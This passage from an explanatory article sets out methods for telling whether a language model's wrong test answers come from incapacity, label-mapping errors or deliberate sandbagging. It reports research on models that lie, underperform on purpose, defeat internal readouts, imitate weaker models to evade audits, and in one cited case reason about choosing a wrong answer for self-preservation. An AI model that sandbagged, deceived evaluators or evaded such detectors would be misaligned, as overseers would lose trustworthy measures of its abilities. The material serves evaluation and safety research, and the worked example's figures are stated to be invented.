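Internal states often add only a little information beyond output probabilities, because these models were less confident when they gave a wrong answer to a question they could answer. The advantage of internal states grows when a model is confidently wrong. When detectors had to distinguish false answers given on instruction from honest ones, the AUROC for output probabilities fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the model's confidence in its false answers rose, while the AUROC for the internal detector stayed near 0.95.

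An AUROC of 0.718 is low for judging single answers. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the unknown questions would catch only about 20% of the hidden answers. At an AUROC of 0.892, it would catch about 54%. An evaluator can do better by combining results from hundreds of questions, since a model with many more flags than expected is suspicious even if no single flag is reliable.

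The method also needs a list of candidate answers. For open questions, Dingeto built this list by sampling several answers from the model. In an honest model, the readout then picked the correct candidate 71% of the time, compared with 42% by chance. The method has no obvious equivalent for a long piece of reasoning or a computer program.

Finally, a model can learn to defeat the readout. Dingeto trained one whose recognition score fell to 0.34, about the level of unknown questions (0.31), although it could still answer 71% of the questions correctly when it was not underperforming. A low reading therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. In this case, the underperformance was still detectable from the model's answers, because only 11% of them were correct, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

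### Why recognition does not show intent

Dingeto calls an answer concealed if the earlier copy of the model gets the question right with the options in every rotated order, and the tested model gets it wrong. The definition doesn't depend on why the tested model is wrong, so it covers both a model that selects mercury and then attaches the wrong letter to it and a model that withholds the answer for some purpose.

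Suppose a developer accidentally fine-tunes a model on data in which every answer letter is off by one. The earlier copy answers the metals question correctly, while the new model still recognizes mercury as the answer but prints "D". Its D score would be high on almost every question it knows, so an evaluator who trusted the detector would conclude that the model was hiding its knowledge. Intact recognition is evidence against ignorance, but it can occur both when a model conceals an answer and when it fails to map the answer to the right letter.

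Dingeto's experiments could not expose this problem, because every test of concealment used a model that had been told or trained to answer wrongly. No condition included a model that recognized the right option but printed the wrong letter by accident.

Even the trained models may not have been misreporting. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, note that a model trained to make false statements might come to believe them, or might produce them by reflex without registering that they are false. High recognition makes it unlikely that Dingeto's models believed their false statements, but they might still have produced them by reflex. Such a reflex is closer to a mapping failure trained into the model, and the purpose behind it is the trainer's.

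The decision could also fail because the recognition signal is present but has too little influence on the choice, as in the base models that Laubrock tested with negated statements. The steering result makes this failure less likely for ordinary questions in Gemma, but it doesn't show what happened on any particular wrong answer.

A correct readout on a single question is not strong evidence that the model knows the answer. If the readout finds the right option for 85% of known questions and 30% of unknown ones, a correct reading multiplies the odds that the model knows the answer by only about 2.8, so a strong case against ignorance requires many questions.

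Evidence of misreporting would have to include something that depends on the reason for the wrong answer. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, looked for a signal of this kind in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered honestly in one condition and underperformed in another. Tan and colleagues averaged the internal states in each condition, took the direction in which the two averages differed, and reset the underperforming model's position along that direction to its honest value. They measured the effect as

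recovery = (accuracy after reset − underperforming accuracy) / (honest accuracy − underperforming accuracy)

Resetting this direction at a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. According to the researchers, the reset works only in layers after the network finishes writing the signal to underperform and before it selects an answer. In another group of models, which underperformed through changes spread over many layers, no single-layer reset worked.

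This is better evidence than recognition alone because it links the wrong answers to a signal that researchers can change without supplying the right answers. Tan and colleagues call the signal "sandbagging intent", but the method finds whatever differs between the two conditions. If a prompt told a model to swap "Yes" and "No", the model would also differ from its ordinary state, and resetting that difference might restore its answers just as well. The researchers knew what the signal meant because they had set up both conditions.

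### Detecting lies

Other detectors try to recognize lying directly. Cooney and colleagues defined a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and tested four detectors on open models. Two are probes that read the model's internal states, one while it gives its answer and the other when it replies to the question "did you lie?" The third uses the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions. The fourth is another language model that reads the written reasoning and the answer.

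The first three worked fairly well when the model was prompted to lie, and generally better on more capable models. They did much worse on 13 models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to deny a hidden behavior. In the table, balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies, so 0.5 is chance. All values are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed → trained | AUROC, instructed → trained |
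|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe after "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The probe on the answer shows why both measures matter. On the trained models, it still tended to score lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its threshold was so badly placed that its classifications were barely better than guessing. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Setting a better one would require examples of the lies the evaluator is trying to find.

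The model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained models. This figure is somewhat inflated because Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favors a detector that reads the reasoning. They had good reason to select examples this way, since they needed evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

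False alarms can also distort published results. An earlier study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging only 1% of honest replies. When Cooney and colleagues corrected how the study's program set the threshold, the share of lies caught on one test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Asking the model directly also has problems. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, the model researchers most often train for such experiments, is unreliable when it reports on itself. Its admissions and denials are therefore both weak evidence.

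A model's stated confidence can be uninformative even when its internal activations reveal an error. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (August 2026) tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on multi-step arithmetic problems in which an earlier result had been replaced with a wrong one. Probes detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98. The models almost always stated confidence at one end of the scale or the other, and their error rates were about the same at both ends.

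The probes could not predict which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. A probe can therefore read what a model's states contain almost perfectly and still reveal almost nothing about what the model will answer. This finding is less certain than the detection result, because most of the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without a planted error, so there were few right answers for the error to spoil.

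### What happened in a blind audit

In the auditing game of December 2025, the team looking for sandbagging did not know which models underperformed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that the team classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. Deception probes correctly flagged one underperforming model, but they also responded to harmless quirks in others, so the team could not tell which warnings to trust.

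In the second phase, the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test restored full performance in every underperforming model. But it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so an improvement did not show that a model had been deliberately underperforming. This matters less to a developer who only wants to know how capable a model is, because the higher score is the useful one either way.

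The game involved one team and a handful of models trained for it, so we can't use its results to estimate how often an audit would fail in practice. But they do show that methods can look promising when researchers know the answer and still mislead them when they don't.

### Recovering ability by disturbing the model

Training with correct answers can teach a model as well as reveal what it knows. Disturbing the network at random teaches it nothing, so a higher score afterwards should mean that the ability was already there. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this by adding random noise to the models' weights. An ordinary model should get worse. An underperforming one might improve, if the noise disrupts the underperformance before it destroys the ability. Their measure is

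improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

For ordinary models, the average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14, slightly above 1 because the best of many noisy versions will often beat the original by luck. For underperforming models, it was between 1.18 and 10.3. The largest values need careful interpretation because the ratio depends on the starting score. A model that rises from 5% to 50% has a ratio of 10, while one that starts at 50% cannot exceed 2. The most relevant case was Mistral Large, which underperformed without being told to, although its task material gave it a reason. Its ratio was 1.52, compared with 1.08 when the material rewarded a good score, but each figure comes from a single measurement.

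More recent results suggest that noise is unreliable. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) compared it with a more selective method. The researchers recorded how strongly the activity of different attention heads varied together when a model answered honestly and when a prompt made it underperform. They then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections within their group. In all four models tested, this recovered more accuracy than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did on average. It lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

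In a stronger version, they adjusted the selected heads by training on a few correct answers. The table shows accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Underperforming | With random noise | With adjusted heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 33.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 56.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 45.9% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 40.7% | 76.8% |

Noise helped Qwen and Llama a good deal, Mistral a little and GPT-OSS not at all. In two versions of Mistral that had learned to underperform in training, accuracy was about 16% with noise and about 52% with adjusted heads. A model whose score does not rise with noise may therefore still be hiding an ability.

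The adjusted heads work better, but they raise the same problem as the auditing game, because training on correct answers can also improve a model that was doing its best. However, an evaluator could use them without knowing how to unlock the ability. Niyigaba and colleagues chose the heads without using the password that, when included in the prompt, makes the two trained versions of Mistral answer properly.

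Like a recognized answer, an ability recovered through an intervention does not show whether the model was deliberately underperforming or making an ordinary error. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested models that had no reason to underperform, and pushing their internal states towards the answer a probe had found still raised their accuracy.

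## How an evaluator can assign a wrong answer to its cause

No single test shows why a model gave a wrong answer, but an evaluator can narrow down the cause by asking the same questions under conditions that should affect each possible cause differently. The following procedure combines methods from separate studies. It is not an established standard, so its error rates are unknown.

1. Separate unusable outputs from wrong answers.
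2. Repeat the unchanged prompt to measure noise.
3. Ask the same questions with natural, neutral and reversed responses, and with the options in a different order.
4. Change what the prompt says the score will be used for.
5. Ask the model to review its own working.
6. If the model's weights are available, read its internal judgment.

### Unusable outputs and noise

Some outputs count as errors although they contain no answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of eight cybersecurity tests, in which GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on one test. The program allowed five tokens per answer, but the service rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the right answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

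On another test, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. Its accuracy was 100% if the evaluator counted only readable answers and 0.2% if they counted every question. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) treats a cut-off reply as missing instead of wrong, and calculates the range of results that the missing answers could produce. For Gemma-4 this range would be 0.2% to 100%, which reveals almost nothing about its ability. Gemma-4 scored 70.9% on a standardized version of the test.

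Refusals and answers that hit the length limit are often a small share of failures. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), 95% of 5,823 failed attempts by 18 models were wrong answers, 3% were refusals and 2% hit the length limit. But a marking program can also reject right answers. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, switched from free-text questions that required an exact match to multiple-choice questions, and the number of apparent reasoning failures fell from 168 to 77. Some of that drop may be because a list of options can make a question easier.

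The answer key may be wrong too. Berriche and colleagues used a search-based checker on 998 questions where most models disagreed with the key, and it found the key wrong in 238. In *KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean-language tests, about a tenth of the 5,808 responses marked incorrect were missing or invalid outputs or answers to defective questions.

Even a valid wrong answer may not recur. Psychologists distinguish test-retest reliability, which is agreement between repeats of the same test, from parallel-forms reliability, which is agreement between equivalent versions of it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies both ideas to language models. It warns that repeats are necessary even when the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens, is zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a temperature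 of zero prevented 43% to 79% of changed verdicts when models judged other models' answers, and it recommends three to five repeats.

Satla and Nagaraj's relabeling experiment shows why the evaluator should follow individual answers and not just the score. They gave 41 model versions 60 reasoning questions, 50 of which had an objectively right answer. Each question appeared in its original form, with the labels moved to different options, with the options in a different order, and once more in its original form. GPT-4o got 39 of the 50 objective questions right both before and after relabeling, but five right answers became wrong, five wrong ones became right, and one wrong answer changed to another wrong answer.

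If H is the share of all answers that change from right to wrong and B the share that change from wrong to right, then

accuracy after − accuracy before = B − H

For GPT-4o, both shares were 10%, so the score did not change. Only 31 questions were answered correctly in all three versions (original, relabeled and reordered).

Relabeling changed 11 of the 50 GPT-4o answers, while an exact repeat changed four. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 if the two sets of changes are independent, so chance could explain a good part of it. Satla and Nagaraj also chose GPT-4o as an example after seeing the data. Their averages over all 60 questions are firmer evidence. Relabeling changed about 7 points more answers than a repeat did in one group of 18 model versions, and about 12 points more in a group of ten. In another 13 versions, which ran without a temperature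 setting, the difference was under 1 point. The groups contain different models, so the lack of a temperature setting may not explain the smaller difference.

A model with weak knowledge may switch between options, so an answer that changes with its label is not necessarily a mapping failure. GPT-4o's equal gains and losses fit weak knowledge at least as well as a mapping failure. Satla and Nagaraj suggest trying several label assignments on each question and repeating the original prompt as a reference. If one assignment produces the same wrong answer on every repeat and the others produce the right one, that assignment is a likely cause.

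### Changing the response and the consequences

The third step needs neutral responses as well as reversed ones, but neutral responses can themselves be hard. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026), the classifier LAYA was right 56.4% of the time when options had their original names, 27.8% when they had letters, and 15.5% when each name was moved to a neighboring option's definition. The misplaced names lowered accuracy by 12 points compared with letters and by 41 points compared with the original names. This is another reason to compare each reversal with the natural assignment of the same responses.

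The same study tested Jev, which LAYA imitates. Misaligned "yes" and "no" names changed 32.5% of Jev's decisions. Repeating the test unchanged altered at most 1.33%, so noise explains very little of the effect.

An evaluator should vary labels and positions independently. Satla and Nagaraj asked models to pick any one of the labels ZK, MP, RV and QT, and varied the order in which they appeared. A version of Cohere's Command picked RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, regardless of its position. Grok 3 picked the first label 50 times out of 50. If the same label had always come first, an evaluator could not have distinguished a preference for that label from a preference for the first position.

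In the fourth step, the evaluator should keep the question the same and change the text around it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) does this with medical documents. The user wants help with personal study notes on chest injuries in one version and with an emergency department's treatment protocol in the other.

A threat might also affect answers just by being alarming. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that threats and tips had no meaningful effect on average scores, although results on individual questions sometimes changed a great deal. A good control is a note that attaches the same threat to low scores. *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) used two such notes. One warned that developers would remove abilities from a model that scored too low, and the other warned that they would do so if it scored above 50%. On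 MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.8% with the warning about low scores and 78.8% with the warning about high scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 80.3% and 80.8%. Neither difference clearly exceeds the noise. This is weak evidence that these models would never underperform, because a plain warning may not have been convincing.

The choice of questions can create a false effect. *Propensities Please* counts only questions that the model answered correctly without the warning, which is reasonable because the model has shown that it can answer them. But the score on these questions starts at 100%, so noise alone will lower it when the warning is added. A second run without the warning would show how much of the drop is due to noise and should be subtracted.

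### Reviewing the work and reading the judgment

The review should include right answers as well as wrong ones. Rao and colleagues left right answers out of their test of Claude Sonnet 4, but Satla and Nagaraj gave models both correct and incorrect proposed answers. In one part of their study, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer in the matched comparison. Questions this easy can't help separate the causes, because every model passes.

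The result of a review can also depend on whether it takes place in the original conversation or a new one. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) studied models that fail to produce a name from its definition. When asked about the missing name in a new conversation, the models tended to answer about whichever name they associated with the definition, so the paper recommends asking in the original conversation. Rao and colleagues avoided this problem by including the full working in the new conversation. If the evaluator suspects misreporting, they should run the review both with and without the threat, because a model that had a reason to give a wrong answer still has that reason when asked to check it.

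Asking the model how confident it is may not help. In the naming study, the model's stated confidence distinguished failures from successes no better than chance, although signals computed from the model did distinguish them.

In the sixth step, the evaluator can use such signals by turning each option into a proposed answer, asking the model whether it is correct, and applying the isolated judgment that Jang and colleagues developed. If this judgment stays accurate while the printed answers get worse, the model is probably still choosing correctly, but the errors could come from either mapping failure or misreporting.

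### A worked example

Steps 3 and 4 are most useful together. Suppose an evaluator asks 200 four-option questions in two response formats. In the natural format, the model prints the letter next to its chosen option. In the reversed format, it prints the mirrored letter (D for A, C for B, B for C and A for D). Each format comes with either a neutral note or a threat to remove abilities from a model that scores well. The model answers every question in all four conditions. The percentages in the table are invented.

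| Cause | Natural, neutral | Reversed, neutral | Natural, threatening | Reversed, threatening | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Mapping failure | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Misreporting | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Mapping failure and misreporting | 80% | 50% | 30% | 27% | 27 points |

The standard error of a single score p on n questions is

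standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points, for a score of 80% on 200 questions, and 3.5 points for a score of 50%. The drops of 30 and 50 points in the table are therefore far too large to be due to chance.

The interaction contrast measures whether the cost of the reversed format depends on the stakes:

interaction = (natural − reversed, neutral) − (natural − reversed, threatening)

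The contrast is (80 − 50) − (80 − 50) = 0 for a mapping failure alone and (80 − 80) − (30 − 30) = 0 for misreporting alone. A contrast far from zero suggests more than one cause.

The 27% in the bottom row follows from a simple model. Let a be the share of questions on which the model settles on the right option, and f the share on which it forgets to mirror the letter. If it settles on a wrong option and also forgets to mirror, it prints the required letter by luck one time in three. Its score is then

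score = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f / 3

With f = 0.41, an a of 0.8 gives 50% and an a of 0.3 gives 27%. The two faults do not influence each other in this model. The interaction appears because forgetting to mirror mostly spoils right choices, and under threat few right choices remain. If the four scores were independent, the standard error of the interaction would be

√(Σ p(1 − p) / n) = √((0.16 + 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.20) / 200) = 0.064

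so 27 points is about four standard errors from zero.

Using the same questions throughout also makes the comparisons more precise. In the mapping-failure row, the reversed format would turn about 65 right answers into wrong ones and 5 wrong answers into right ones. The standard error of the 30-point loss is then √((0.35 − 0.30²) / 200), or 3.6 points, compared with 4.5 points for two separate sets of questions. Averaging repeated answers can reduce the error further. In one paired comparison in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), it reduces the standard error from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

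The wrong letters are further evidence of the cause. Of the 100 errors in the reversed format, about 73 would be the letter next to the right option, mostly because the model chose the right option but did not mirror its letter. If the model were guessing, only a third of its errors would be that letter.

The incapacity row requires two checks. Models can sometimes score above 25% without knowing the subject, because the options reveal the answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed models only the options of 400 legal questions. Nova Pro stayed at chance, but the scores of Sonnet and GPT-5.6 differed by 18 points. The evaluator should therefore measure each model's score on the options alone instead of assuming it is 25%. A model that cannot attach letters to options would also score about 25% in every condition, so the test needs a version in which the model answers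 in words.

The next table gives the result to expect from each test if only one cause is present.

| Test | Incapacity | Mapping failure | Misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed response | Little change | Score falls | Little change |
| Answer in words | Score stays low | Score recovers | Score stays low under threat |
| Threat attached to high scores | Little change | Little change | Score falls |
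| Review of its own working | Few reliable corrections | Most errors corrected | Corrections mainly without the threat |
| Internal judgment | Right answer hard to read | Right answer readable | Right answer readable |

### Where the procedure fails

Mixed causes are a problem for step 3 if the evaluator tests the formats only under threat. In the invented example, the reversed format then lowers the score by just 3 points, which is less than one standard error, so the evaluator misses the mapping failure. Testing the formats under neutral stakes avoids this.

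Mixed causes can also make step 4 fail. In one of Chaudhary's examples, a model wrote that it would select B, a wrong option, to preserve itself, but then submitted A, the correct one. Its score would not reveal that it had intended to misreport. The pattern of four scores also describes a set of questions, so even when it shows a clear mixture, an evaluator cannot tell from it which cause produced a particular wrong answer.

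Step 4 fails completely if the model recognizes the test and assumes that every version has consequences. The model would then underperform even with the neutral note, scoring about 30% in all four conditions. On 200 questions, that is within two standard errors of the 25% expected from guessing, so a capable model would appear to lack the knowledge. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that recognition can also distort results in the other direction, because a model may behave badly when it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real effect.

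*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding that inserting or deleting remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models, but also cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may change their behavior without any such remark. An evaluator therefore can't rule out the problem by searching the written reasoning for mentions of a test. An evaluator with access to the weights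 may still find the right answer using step 6, which would at least be evidence against incapacity.

Step 5 works poorly when a model has learned a habit from wrong labels. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a triangle's area was 24 but kept writing 48, even after noticing the error. Steps 2 to 4 would not help much either. If the habit is tied to the number 48, the model may give that answer on every repeat, in every response format and whatever the stakes, just as it would if it could not solve the problem. The best evidence that it can solve the problem is its written working, which reaches 24. If the evaluator's answer key contains the same wrong label as the training data, the test will mark 48 as correct, and only checking the key in step 1 can reveal the mistake.

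Evaluators who see only a model's outputs cannot carry out step 6. They can still find large effects of format and stakes, and a score below chance would be another warning sign. The pattern of right and wrong answers may also help. Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates how likely a model of a given ability is to answer each question correctly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used it to look for unexpected patterns, such as failures on questions that a model of that ability should get right. The method detected models that underperformed selectively but largely missed those that underperformed on everything.

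A model can also imitate a weaker model's pattern of answers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, underperforming models trained on a weaker model's outputs were harder to detect than those trained to follow instructions to do badly. If a model that imitates a weaker one gives the same answers whatever the prompt says about consequences, an evaluator may be unable to distinguish it from a model that really is weaker from its outputs alone.
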